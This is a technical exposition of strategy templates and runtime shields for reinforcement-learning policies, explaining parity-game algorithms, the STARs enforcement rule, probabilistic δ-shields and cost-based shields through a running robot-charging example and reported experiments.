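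Suppose Hall has a fourth action, repair, which leads to a repair bay called Bay, from which the robot returns to Hall. The operator allows only finitely many repairs, which adds FG ¬Bay to the rule. The template marks repair as a co-live edge, so the robot may take it any finite number of times but must eventually stop. A live group could not express this, because a robot that alternates between go and repair uses go infinitely often and still keeps visiting Bay.

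### Computing a template along with the winning region

Anand and colleagues study games against an opponent, who would decide whether the robot falls from Ledge. They obtain the template by recording extra information while computing the winning region. For a safety objective, the unsafe edges are the robot's moves out of the winning region, and the template needs only these edges to capture every winning strategy.

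A Büchi objective, such as GF Charger, also needs live groups. The algorithm works backwards from the target:

1. Compute the winning region, mark the robot's edges that leave it as unsafe, and ignore all states outside it. Let T be the set of target states.
2. Add to T every state from which all paths lead into T, whatever the robot and the opponent do.
3. Find the states outside T where the robot can move into T in one step. The edges that do this form a live group. Add the states to T.
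4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until T contains the whole winning region.

For the robot, T starts as {Charger}. Step 2 does not add Hall, because the robot could stay there and work. In step 3, the algorithm finds that go leads from Hall to Charger, so it makes go a live group and stops.

If the way to Charger led through a doorway where the robot could turn back, the algorithm would produce two groups, one containing the edge from the doorway to Charger and the other containing the edge from Hall to the doorway. A robot that is in Hall infinitely often must then enter the doorway infinitely often, and from there move to Charger infinitely often. If Hall had two chargers next to it, the edges to both would form a single group, so the robot could always use the same charger. The algorithm takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges.

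Parity objectives combine these ideas. The algorithm extends Zielonka's recursive method, which starts with the highest number in the game. If that number is even, the algorithm adds live groups leading towards it from states where the robot can force a visit, and solves the remaining states separately. If the number is odd, the robot has to avoid it in the long run, so the algorithm removes the states from which the opponent can force a visit and looks for a region where the robot wins without them. Edges leading out of this region become co-live, and live groups elsewhere lead into it.

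A single parity objective can express the rule with the repair bay by giving Bay the number 3, Charger 2 and all other states 1. We leave out Ledge and Pit, where the robot cannot win. The highest number is 3, which is odd, so the algorithm removes Bay. In the rest of the game, the highest number is 2 and the robot can always reach Charger, which gives the live group {go}. The robot therefore wins from Charger and Hall without using Bay. Because repair leads out of this region, it becomes co-live. Bay needs no live group because its only edge leads back to Hall.

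In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of priorities, as it does for Zielonka's method. Computing the template doesn't change the bound.

### Adding objectives and losing actions

Anand and colleagues extract a strategy from a template by deleting the unsafe and co-live edges and alternating between the remaining edges in each state. The robot then alternates between work and go. Extraction takes linear time but requires a template without conflicts, which means that after the deletion every state still has at least one edge and every source state of a live group still has an edge from that group. Templates computed for a single objective always meet these conditions.

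If a new objective arrives later, the algorithm computes its template separately and merges it with the old one. The merged template may contain a conflict, for example when one objective makes an edge live and another makes it co-live. The algorithm then gives the conflicted states the highest odd number in every objective, which requires the run to visit them only finitely often, and recomputes the templates.

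This way of resolving conflicts never produces a wrong strategy, but it can miss a correct one. Anand and colleagues give an example that also applies to the robot. The states are Charger, Hall and Bay. The first objective is FG ¬Bay, and the second is "if the robot charges infinitely often, it must also visit Bay infinitely often". The robot can satisfy both by working in Hall forever. Written as a parity objective, the second assigns 0 to Hall, 1 to Charger and 2 to Bay. Since 2 is the highest number and the robot can always reach Bay, the algorithm makes the repair action a live group. The first objective makes the same action co-live. To resolve the conflict, the algorithm requires the robot to visit Hall only finitely often, which is impossible because Charger and Bay both lead back there. It therefore reports an empty winning region, although the robot can win from all three states.

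A method that is both fast and complete is unlikely to exist, because deciding whether a strategy can satisfy even two parity objectives at once is coNP-complete, and no known algorithm solves coNP-complete problems efficiently in every case. In practice, it matters how often the faster method misses a solution.

Anand and colleagues compared their tool, PeSTel, with GenZiel, a complete algorithm for conjunctions of parity objectives. They adapted the test games from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that synthesise controllers.

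| Test | Mean time, PeSTel | Mean time, GenZiel | Games in which PeSTel was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 games, all objectives given at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| More than 1,400 games, all objectives given at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| The same 1,400 games, objectives added one by one | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

When all objectives were known in advance, PeSTel was faster than GenZiel in most games but slower on average. It was slow on games with an empty winning region, which GenZiel detects quickly. When the objectives arrived one by one, PeSTel could reuse its earlier templates, while GenZiel had to start again each time. PeSTel exceeded the ten-second limit once in the middle test and twice in the last one, while GenZiel never did. PeSTel did not return too small a winning region in any test.

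These results suggest that harmful conflicts are rare, but the larger set of games combined existing objectives with randomly generated ones. Engineers may add requirements that conflict more systematically, for example when one limits the use of a corridor that another needs.

Templates also help when an action becomes unavailable. If an edge fails permanently, the algorithm marks it as unsafe and checks for conflicts. If there is none, it can extract a new strategy immediately. If there is one, it solves the game again without the failed edge, so it finds a winning strategy whenever one exists. If go sometimes fails but is available on infinitely many visits to Hall, the robot can work when go is unavailable and go when it is available.

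Anand and colleagues tested more than 200 games by disabling randomly chosen edges. Most games had no conflict even when 30% of the edges could fail, and the conflicts that did occur affected very few states. Real failures may be less evenly spread, since one broken motor can disable the same action in every state.

### Replacing chance by a game

The robot's environment behaves randomly, so if *go* fails half the time, the robot still wins almost surely by retrying. An opponent who chose the outcome could make every attempt fail.

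*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends templates to games with both an opponent and random states. An MDP is the special case without an opponent. If an action has several possible outcomes, its edge leads to an intermediate random state, which has an edge for each outcome. For the unreliable go, this intermediate state is Try, which leads to Charger or back to Hall.

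To compute the template, Phalakarn and colleagues replace each random state with a small group of ordinary states, a construction known as a gadget that they take from earlier work by Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger. They use the lowest-number convention for parity, but the idea is the same with the robot's numbers, 2 for Charger and 1 for all other states. At Try, the opponent has two options:

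- The opponent chooses the outcome, but the run passes through a state with the number 2.
- The robot chooses the outcome, and the run passes through a state with the number 1.

If the opponent chooses the outcome infinitely often, the run contains infinitely many 2s and the robot wins anyway. Otherwise, the robot chooses every outcome from some point on, and it can choose Charger. So the opponent can cause any finite number of failures but not an endless series, just as chance, with probability one, does not produce an endless series of failures.

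For objectives with more numbers, the gadget has three layers. The opponent chooses a pair of neighbouring numbers, and the robot then picks one of them. If that number is even, the opponent chooses the outcome, and if it is odd, the robot does. At the end of the range, there may be a single number instead of a pair.

The algorithm then computes a template for the game without random states and deletes all conditions on edges inside the gadgets. For the unreliable go, this leaves a live group containing the edge from Hall to Try, which requires the robot to keep trying. A run that follows the template may still fail forever, but such runs have probability zero, so the template guarantees almost-sure satisfaction.

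### From a template to a single policy

The simplest way to obtain a policy is again to delete the unsafe and co-live edges, then alternate between the remaining edges or choose among them at random. The resulting policy never uses a co-live edge, although the template allows finitely many uses. In the repair bay example, it would never send the robot for a repair.

Phalakarn and colleagues propose a more permissive method. Every safe edge starts with weight 1, and the policy chooses edges with probabilities proportional to their weights. Each use of a co-live edge multiplies its weight by α < 1, and each use of an edge in a live group multiplies its weight by β ≥ 1. They argue that, with probability one, the policy then uses each co-live edge only finitely often.

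This does not hold for all the allowed values. With α = 1/2 and β = 1, after k repairs, repair has weight 1/2^k, while work and go each still have weight 1. The robot then makes 2^(k+1) + 1 visits to Hall, on average, before the next repair. The wait gets longer each time but always ends, so the robot visits Bay infinitely often with probability one. With β > 1, the weight of go keeps growing, so the chance of a repair falls quickly enough that the repairs stop. Setting β > 1 works only in states that also have an edge from a live group. Reducing the weight of repair on every visit to Hall, even when the robot does not take that edge, would work in general, provided that another safe edge keeps its weight.

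*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) puts the condition on the probabilities of actions. It studies games in which both players move at the same time and often have to randomise to win. The probabilities that a strategy assigns to a co-live action over time must have a finite sum. If the robot chooses repair with probability 1/2 on the first visit, 1/4 on the second and so on, the sum is 1 and the repairs eventually stop with probability one. A constant positive probability, however small, gives an infinite sum, so the template rules it out.

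The size of a template can also affect the extracted policy. Phalakarn and colleagues define size as the number of edges listed in all three parts. In their example, two rooms are connected to each other, each has a door to a target room, and the robot has to reach the target. The robot can't move from the first room to the second infinitely often without also moving back or passing through the target. Marking the edge in one direction as co-live allows exactly the same runs as marking both, but a method that deletes co-live edges keeps one more edge under the smaller template. Small templates also need less memory and may cause fewer conflicts when combined with others. Phalakarn and colleagues left open the problem of finding the smallest template equivalent to a given one.

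### Why exact probabilities do not matter

Phalakarn and colleagues assume that the model moves from a random state to each of its successors with equal probability. This restriction does not affect almost-sure winning, which in a finite model depends only on which transitions are possible.

If go succeeds with probability p > 0, the probability that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. It falls below 0.1% after 10 attempts when p = 0.5 and after 688 when p = 0.01. The same argument applies after every charge, so a robot that keeps trying charges infinitely often with probability one for either value of p, though it may have to wait much longer when p = 0.01.

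The general argument is similar. If a run visits a random state infinitely often, then with probability one it takes every edge from that state infinitely often (Chatterjee, 2012, lecture slides). The states that a run visits infinitely often therefore form an end component with probability one, meaning a set in which the policy can keep the run forever and can reach any state from any other. The graph of possible transitions determines the end components, and the highest number in each determines whether visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the parity objective.

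Whether a policy can reach a winning end component with probability one also depends only on the graph. Suppose that from every point in a run, the policy reaches the component within n steps with probability at least q > 0. The probability that it has not reached the component after kn steps is then at most (1 − q)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. Changing the transition probabilities may change q, but q stays positive as long as the same transitions are possible.

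The model must be finite and its probabilities fixed. Suppose the charging contact wears out, so that attempt k succeeds with probability 1/(k + 1)². Each attempt could succeed, but the probability that infinitely many attempts all fail is 1/2. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, because its positive transition probabilities have a minimum and so cannot shrink towards zero.

The results also depend heavily on whether a transition is possible at all. Suppose go leads to Ledge once in a billion attempts. A robot that charges infinitely often must choose go infinitely often, so it eventually falls into Pit with probability one. The almost-sure winning region is then empty, and V_min(Hall) for the full rule rises from 0 to 1. These results are correct for an infinite run but may be of little use to an operator who plans to retire the robot after a million charges. The designer therefore has to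 decide which remote possibilities to include in the model before computing a template.

Because templates need only the graph, so do the shields that Anand and colleagues build from them in *Follow the STARs*.

### Which winning policies a template omits

Anand and colleagues call their templates permissive because each captures infinitely many winning strategies. They prove that a template captures all winning strategies only for safety objectives. In a version of their example of an omitted strategy, the robot can also board a cart, and someone else decides whether the cart goes to Charger or back to Hall. The robot boards the cart after each charge and chooses go if the cart brings it back to Hall. This strategy always wins, because the robot reaches Charger after at most one failed ride. But if the cart always goes to Charger, the robot is in Hall infinitely often and never uses go,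 which violates the live group {go}.

With a random cart, the template can omit an even simpler policy. Suppose each ride ends at Charger with probability 1/2 and otherwise back in Hall. A robot that always boards the cart charges infinitely often with probability one and needs no memory. The algorithm returns the live group {go} because only go leads directly from Hall to Charger, and it does not add the cart once Hall has a live group. The robot's policy never uses go, so it doesn't follow the template. A shield based on the template would make the robot use go from time to time, even though the robot was already satisfying the rule.

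The template omits these policies because its conditions are local. The formula GF Charger describes every acceptable run, but it doesn't indicate which action helps in Hall. A live group indicates this, but favours the routes the algorithm found first.

Earlier work by Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz uses more complicated templates to describe all winning strategies. According to Anand and colleagues, those templates take longer to compute and lose more solutions when several objectives are combined. No implementation was available for a direct comparison, so it remains unclear how large these drawbacks are in practice.

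A robot that follows the template may still charge very rarely, because a live group sets no deadline. If it chooses go with probability 0.001 on each visit to Hall, it works 999 times on average before each charge.

This freedom also means that there is no best policy. With the robot's rewards and the discount factor of 0.9, working forever has a value of 10 but violates the rule. Working 50 times before the first charge has a value of at least 9.94, and working longer brings the value as close to 10 as desired without reaching it. An agent that maximises discounted reward therefore has a reason to postpone charging as long as possible. If the battery lasts only 200 steps, the designer must add an explicit deadline.

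### Thresholds between zero and one

No published strategy template appears to handle an accepted violation probability strictly between 0 and 1. The closest extensions change other parts of the problem. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) covers energy objectives, which concern a quantity that accumulates along a run, such as battery charge, and mean-payoff objectives, which concern the long-run average of such a quantity. The templates for random environments and for simultaneous moves both require almost-sure winning.

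The existing edge conditions do not suit such a threshold. With ν = 0.1, the robot may take the shortcut once in total if it otherwise follows the rule. Marking the shortcut as unsafe excludes this policy. Marking it as co-live allows any finite number of shortcuts, and twenty of them raise the risk of a fall to 88%. A live group would be worse, because it would require the robot to take the shortcut infinitely often if it kept returning to Hall.

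Whether another shortcut is acceptable depends on how much risk the robot has already taken. A controller that lists the allowed actions for each state can guarantee a threshold only if every policy that chooses from its lists is safe enough. The robot's list for Hall would therefore have to exclude the shortcut, because otherwise the robot could take it on every visit.

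## Enforcing a template on a learned policy at run time

A strategy template constrains infinite runs, but a robot in Hall has to choose its next action, and the live group {go} does not specify when it should charge. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues turn templates into post-shields for trained policies, called "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields" (STARs). The policy assigns a probability to each action, and the shield shifts these probabilities further towards a live group each time the robot passes up a chance to use it. Like the template, the shield needs only the graph of possible transitions, not the rewards or the policy's inner workings.

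### The update rule

Let μ(a) be the probability that the trained policy gives to action a in the current state. The shield keeps a count n(a) of how often the robot has taken each co-live action a. For each live group H, it also keeps a count n(H) of visits to the group's source states since the robot last took an action from the group. The enforcement parameter γ > 0 determines how strongly these counts affect the weights.

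| Action a | New weight |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 |
| Co-live | μ(a) − γ · n(a) |
| In a live group H | μ(a) + γ · n(H) |
| Any other | μ(a) |

The shield then sets negative weights to zero and divides all weights by their sum. It removes every action whose normalized weight is at or below a threshold θ and divides the remaining weights by their sum. The robot samples its action from this distribution.

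Suppose the trained policy in Hall assigns probability 0.85 to work, 0.05 to go and 0.10 to the shortcut, and let γ = 0.1. After n visits without charging, work has weight 0.85, go has 0.05 + 0.1n and the shortcut has 0. The shares before the shield applies θ are as follows.

| Visits without charging | work | go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
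| 76 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With θ = 0.1, the shield removes work after 76 such visits, so the robot has to charge on the next one. The probability of working 76 times in a row is about 10⁻⁵¹, and on average the robot works fewer than four times before it goes to Charger. The threshold matters only in the worst case, because without it the rule would still hold almost surely, though not on every run.

The threshold can also remove live actions. Immediately after a charge, go has a share of 0.06, so with θ = 0.1 the robot must work at least once before it can charge again. A larger threshold can leave the robot with no action. With θ = 0.5, the shield removes both work and go after the robot has worked eight times, because each then has a share of exactly 0.5. Setting θ below 1 divided by the number of available actions prevents this, because at least one action always has a share above θ.

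A similar problem arises if the trained policy always chooses an unsafe action, because all weights may then be zero. Anand and colleagues therefore assume that the policy gives every available action a positive probability. A designer can meet this assumption by adding a small amount to each probability before applying the shield.

For co-live actions, repeated subtraction eventually reduces the weight to zero. If the policy chooses repair with probability 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1 after one repair and to 0 after two, so the robot makes at most two repairs in total. The weights that Phalakarn and colleagues propose shrink without reaching zero, so they don't limit the number of repairs.

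### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem states that every shielded run starting in the winning region satisfies the objective, surely or almost surely depending on the kind of template. The proof covers each part of the template. Unsafe actions have weight zero, and the weight of a co-live action reaches zero after at most 1/γ uses. For a live group, Anand and colleagues show that an action outside the group has a share of at most 1/(1 + γ · n(H)). This bound falls to θ once n(H) reaches (1/θ − 1)/γ, and the shield then removes the action. For γ = θ = 0.1, this takes at most 90 visits; the exact figure for the robot is 76.

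The bound also lets the designer set a deadline, which the template alone does not allow. With θ = 0.1, choosing γ = 0.45 ensures the robot never works more than 20 times between charges. Deadlines become much weaker when the route has several stages. If the robot must pass through a doorway where it can turn back, it may reach the doorway only once in 90 visits to Hall, and charge only once in 90 visits to the doorway. The guaranteed limit is then about 8,100 visits to Hall, and it grows exponentially with the number of stages.

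A second theorem limits how much the shield changes the robot's behaviour over a finite time. For any length l and any ε > 0, the designer can choose γ and θ so that the shield lowers the probability of each history of length l that can still continue to a satisfying run, but by less than ε. The theorem limits only decreases, because the probability of blocked actions moves to the allowed ones and makes some histories more likely. For example, the original policy works ten times in a row with probability 0.20. With γ = 0.1 this drops to about 0.01, but with γ = 0.001 it rises to about 0.54, because most of the shortcut's probability moves to work. Longer histories need a smaller γ, since the counters have more time to grow, and θ must be small enough not to remove rare but acceptable actions.

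Anand and colleagues also measure interference as the long-run average distance between the original and shielded probabilities. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, and the designer can weight some histories more than others. The average can be made as small as desired if the template contains only live groups, but not if it contains unsafe actions. In Hall, the distance is always at least 0.10 because the shield must move all of the shortcut's probability to other actions.

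The results on reward need further conditions. If every state of the MDP belongs to the winning region, the shielded policy's discounted reward can be made as close as desired to the original policy's. This follows from the theorem on finite histories, because discounting makes late rewards negligible. The robot's full model fails the condition because Ledge and Pit are outside the winning region, and no choice of γ can recover the reward that the shortcut earns. Anand and colleagues suggest training the policy within the winning region, for example with a safety pre-shield, and enforcing liveness afterwards.

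For average reward, the winning region must also be strongly connected, meaning that the robot can get from any state in it to any other. Suppose all the reward is upstairs and the only charger is in a basement behind a one-way door. The robot must eventually go down to satisfy GF Charger, so its average reward is zero for any γ. With a small γ, it could still keep most of its discounted reward by delaying the descent. For parity objectives with more than two numbers, the robot must also be able to reach a state with a higher even number from every state with an odd number.

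Charger and Hall meet both conditions. The next table shows how γ affects the robot's long-run behaviour in these two states, with θ = 0.01 and a reward of 1 for each work step. In the first row, the shield only blocks the shortcut.

| γ | Average work steps between charges | Share of time at Charger | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 5% | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 6% | 0.87 |
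| 0.01 | 8.0 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 18% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 28% | 0.43 |

### Policies that already satisfy the rule

In the first row, the robot already charges infinitely often with probability one. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the same holds generally in the regions covered by their average-reward theorem. A policy that gives every action a positive probability there visits every state infinitely often, including those with the highest number, which is even. The shield therefore adds nothing to almost-sure satisfaction in the regions where it provably reduces reward only slightly.

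In that case, enforcing the template can greatly change how often the robot reaches its goal. Suppose a policy trained without the charging rule chooses go with probability 0.0001. The robot then works about 10,000 times between charges, on average. With γ = 0.1 and a small θ, it works only about 4.3 times. Because enforcement favours charging more with every visit, the average wait is fairly insensitive to γ. For such a policy, making a small γ a hundred times smaller makes the wait only about ten times longer.

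Anand and colleagues prove a lower bound on this frequency for sure satisfaction. In a region with |Q| states, the designer can choose γ and θ so that every run spends at least a fraction δ of its time in states with an even number, for any δ up to 1/|Q|. This limit seems slightly too high. For Charger and Hall, the best guarantee for every run is one third, while the theorem gives one half, which would require the robot to charge at every opportunity. The counter is zero immediately after a charge, so the shield does not yet favour go and the robot may work once. With almost-sure satisfaction, the frequency also depends on the transition probabilities, so the theorem does not apply.

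In other cases, the robot may satisfy the rule only because of the shield. For example, the co-live counter stops a robot from choosing repair forever. The shield also matters for a policy that always chooses work and for one that may take the shortcut.

### Tests on grids, kitchens and a lunar lander

Anand and colleagues tested STARs on 383 random square grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. Each grid had walls, a region that gave rewards and a goal region that the robot had to visit again and again. In 189 grids the two regions were far apart, and in 194 they were close together. The researchers first computed a policy that maximised average reward without considering the goal, then ran it with the shield for 100,000 steps from a random starting position.

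Raising γ made the robot visit the goal more often and lowered its reward. Both effects were stronger when the regions were far apart, because each visit then took the robot away from its rewards for longer. For comparison, the researchers also perturbed the original policy by making all actions more likely, without directing the robot towards the goal. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often. The perturbed robot wandered around the grid and reached the goal by accident, and its visits stayed very rare even under stronger perturbation.

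This is a weak baseline, since a method with information about the route to the goal should easily beat one without it. Each method's average also covers only the grids where that method came within a given distance of the maximum reward, so the two averages may cover different sets of grids. The experiment included no other published shield because, according to Anand and colleagues, the tools closest to theirs were not accessible and no existing method lets the user adjust the level of enforcement during a run. They could still have compared their method with a robot that simply walks to the goal every n steps, which would have required no other group's software and would have shown how much the gradual adjustment of probabilities contributes.

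A second test used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook together. The rule required them to keep producing soups that met additional recipe requirements. The test measured how long the shield took to compute as the model of the kitchen grew from 68,000 to 2.2 million states. Computing the shield took about an hour for models with millions of states, but this is done only once, before the agents start.

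The third test applied the method to a case its theory doesn't cover. In LunarLander, a standard simulation of a spacecraft landing with thrusters, the researchers placed the landing pad at random and trained a policy to land safely anywhere. The state has eight continuous dimensions, but the shield tracked only the lander's horizontal and vertical position on a 60 × 60 grid. In the shield's model, each action moves the lander by exactly one cell, which is far from the real dynamics. The researchers also built a safety shield that only kept the lander from leaving the environment or landing off the pad.

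| Controller | Landings on the pad, 200 runs | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

These figures suggest that a crude grid can be enough to steer a policy that already flies well. They do not test the theorem, because the grid does not describe the lander's possible movements correctly. The lander missed its goal in 13% of runs, which a valid template would have ruled out. The 87% success rate also depends on what Anand and colleagues call the right choice of γ, and they do not describe using a separate set of runs to choose it.

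### Changing the rule during a run

The simplest way to adjust the shield during a run is to change γ. An operator can keep γ low while the battery is full and raise it when the charge runs low. Changing γ a finite number of times does not affect the guarantee, because liveness depends only on what happens in the long run. Anand and colleagues note that this makes discounted reward easy to preserve, because a designer can start with a very small γ, let the robot collect the rewards that count most, and increase γ later.

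The operator can also add a rule. If the robot must now also keep visiting Bay, the shield merges the new template with the old one and keeps a separate counter for each live group. The correctness theorem still holds if the robot is in the combined winning region when the change takes effect. For example, a robot that has passed through a one-way door cannot satisfy a new rule that requires it to return to the room it left. Anand and colleagues argue that this is rarely a problem in practice, because most robots can retrace their steps and reach every relevant place from any safe position. In their grid tests, the robot could reach every place the new rules required from any safe position, so the tests did not examine what happens when a new rule shrinks the winning region.

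Earlier work on adapting shields at run time addressed other parts of the problem. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) computes safety shields while the system runs and tests them on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) handles a changing environment by updating the model and computing a new shield at fixed intervals. STARs need a new template only if a change in the environment alters the set of possible transitions.

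### Blending through a game with costs

The closest earlier method sets a price on interference. Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games*, assign one cost to poor behaviour and another to overriding the controller. The shield minimises the long-run average of

λ · (cost of interference) + (1 − λ) · (cost of behaviour),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. To compute the shield, they solve a game on an MDP. The controller proposes an action, the shield keeps or replaces it, and chance determines the next state. The game treats the controller as an opponent that tries to maximise the cost, which gives a guarantee for any controller. An optimal shield needs no memory beyond the state of the game, so it can be a simple lookup table.

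Suppose, ignoring the shortcut, that each of the robot's work steps costs 1 and each override costs 1. The worst controller always proposes work. With this controller, a shield that never intervenes has an average cost of 1 − λ, while one that always substitutes go intervenes every second step and has an average cost of λ/2. If λ is below 2/3, intervening has the lower average cost, and the robot never works. If λ is above 2/3, the shield accepts every proposal, and the robot never charges under this controller. A behaviour cost that grows with the time since the last charge could let the robot both work and charge, but the designer would have to find suitable values.

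Avni and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic lights controlled by a neural network. Their shield used only the number of cars waiting in each direction, counted up to a limit, and was designed to balance the two roads. It took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the network. For most values of λ, it intervened well under 10% of the time. With a small λ, it intervened too often and made traffic worse. At λ = 0.4, it reduced total waiting time even in traffic similar to the training traffic, and reduced it more in rush-hour traffic. From about λ = 0.5, it no longer intervened.

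In one experiment, a poorly trained controller caused a liveness failure when it got stuck halfway through a simulation and left the main road at a red light. The shield restored the flow of traffic with only 20 interventions, although its costs were based on queue balance rather than liveness. STARs would handle the same failure through a live group for the green light, which would guarantee that the light eventually turns green but would not favor short queues.

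Avni and colleagues' method needs transition probabilities and costs, and it computes a shield that is optimal in the model for the chosen trade-off. They caution that this guarantees nothing about real traffic, because they assume nothing about how closely the model matches it. Their λ is also fixed when the shield is computed, and the method uses only the controller's chosen action, not the probabilities behind it. STARs need only the graph and can change γ at any time, but they don't optimise any measure of performance. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same task, so it is still unclear which produces better behaviour.

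## Risk limits checked state by state

Suppose the robot starts in a storeroom with two exits to Hall. At the first exit it falls into Pit with probability 0.01, and at the second with probability 0.3. The storeroom lies outside the winning region for G ¬Pit, so a classical shield, which allows only actions that keep the robot inside that region, allows neither exit, even though the second is thirty times as dangerous as the first. A threshold of ν = 0.05 would let the robot leave by the first exit but not the second.

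Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, argue that forbidding all risk restricts what a learning agent can explore, and that a risk-free policy may not exist. One of their examples is an autonomous taxi whose collision probability should stay below 0.5%. Even where a perfectly safe policy exists, forbidding all risk can leave the agent little freedom. Heck and colleagues found that, in a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, a classical shield accepted only 2% of the choices made by an agent that ignored safety.

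The simplest way to accept some risk is to keep the classical shield's list of allowed actions for each state but change the test an action must pass. Such a shield is memoryless, so it applies the same test regardless of how much risk the agent has already taken.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Let Q_min(s, a) be the probability of violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the safest possible policy. It is the average of V_min over the possible next states. The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues allows a in s if

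δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s),

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as dangerous as the safest one. In the storeroom, this shield allows the first exit and blocks the second.

Under the multiplicative rule, the safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action available. A fixed limit on Q_min does not guarantee this, because a limit of 0.1 blocks every action in a state where even the safest one has a risk of 0.4. However, the multiplicative rule tolerates more added risk where the risk is already high. With δ = 0.5, it accepts an extra 0.4 in that state, but only 0.001 in a state where the safest action has a risk of 0.001.

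An additive variant, which Heck and colleagues also tested, limits the difference instead of the ratio:

Q_min(s, a) − V_min(s) ≤ ε.

Jansen and colleagues calculate the probabilities by model checking, using an algorithm that computes how likely a model is to satisfy a formula. They apply it to settings where one controlled agent shares a space with others, such as the ghosts in the arcade game PAC-MAN. They observe the ghosts in small mazes and estimate move probabilities from the frequencies. They then build an MDP that records only positions and turns. The dots that PAC-MAN collects affect the score but not the danger, so the MDP leaves them out, which reduces one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

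That is still too large to analyse at once, so they look only ten steps ahead from each decision. They also leave out ghosts too far away to reach PAC-MAN in that time and calculate the risk from each remaining ghost separately. Each model then has roughly a million states. The shield stores the results in a table, so an operator can change δ during a run without a new calculation.

The short horizon also helps to distinguish between actions, because over an infinite run the probability of violation is often one whatever the agent does, which would make all actions look equally bad. It also limits the errors from the learned model of the ghosts, which accumulate over time. But a ten-step horizon misses violations that become unavoidable more than ten steps before they happen. If a one-way corridor of twelve steps leads to Ledge, entering it appears to carry no risk, and the robot cannot turn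 back by the time the fall comes within the horizon.

### Results in a maze and a warehouse

A revised version of the 2018 preprint reports average results over 300 training games in each maze.

| Maze | Time to compute the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
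| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | 61 minutes | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the score by delaying capture, but PAC-MAN still never won. A dot earns 10 points, each step loses 1 and being caught loses 500, so an average score of 340 means PAC-MAN collected at least 84 dots on average before being caught. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep three or four ghosts from encircling PAC-MAN.

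The unshielded agent was a weak baseline. It based its decisions on the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away, so some of the shield's advantage came from looking further ahead. The conference version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), claims that shielded agents need orders of magnitude fewer training episodes. The scores above show a large advantage during training, but not how long an unshielded agent would take to catch up.

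In a simulated warehouse with several forklifts, the researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The share of successful runs rose from 16% without a shield to 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference, so a designer can save much of the computation by shielding only the critical decisions.

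In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer and colleagues avoid precomputing the whole table. Their shield evaluates actions during the run over a finite lookahead, so it analyses only the states the agent may soon reach. For the robot in Hall, a two-step lookahead detects the danger of the shortcut, but a one-step lookahead ends on Ledge and misses the fall. Online shielding saves computation on states the agent never visits, but the shield must finish its analysis before the next decision.

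### How small risks add up

In Hall, work and go have a Q_min of 0 and the shortcut has a Q_min of 0.1. Since V_min(Hall) is 0, the multiplicative rule allows the shortcut only if δ · 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false for every positive δ. The δ-shield is then identical to the classical shield and would block the shortcut even if the chance of a fall were one in a billion.

Adding a small unavoidable danger can reverse this decision. Suppose every step carries an extra 0.1% chance of a fall. Over ten steps, the minimal violation probability in Hall is then about 0.01, and the violation probability with the shortcut is about 0.11. A shield with δ = 0.08 now allows the shortcut on every visit, so the added danger has made the shield less strict.

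The additive rule with ε = 0.1 allows the shortcut in the original model. The test gives the same result on every later visit, so the robot may take the shortcut any number of times.

| Shortcuts taken | Probability of having fallen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 44 | 0.99 |

The probability approaches 1 as the robot continues. With any ε below 0.1, the shield blocks the shortcut. No setting permits exactly one shortcut, which is what the threshold ν = 0.1 for the whole run would allow. With the discount factor of 0.9, taking one shortcut immediately and then working earns a discounted reward of about 12.3, compared with 10 for work alone.

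Heck and colleagues apply the test to the policy's probabilities rather than to single actions. In that version, a smaller ε only delays the fall. With ε = 0.01, the robot may take the shortcut with probability 0.1 on each visit, and if it keeps doing so, it eventually falls with probability one.

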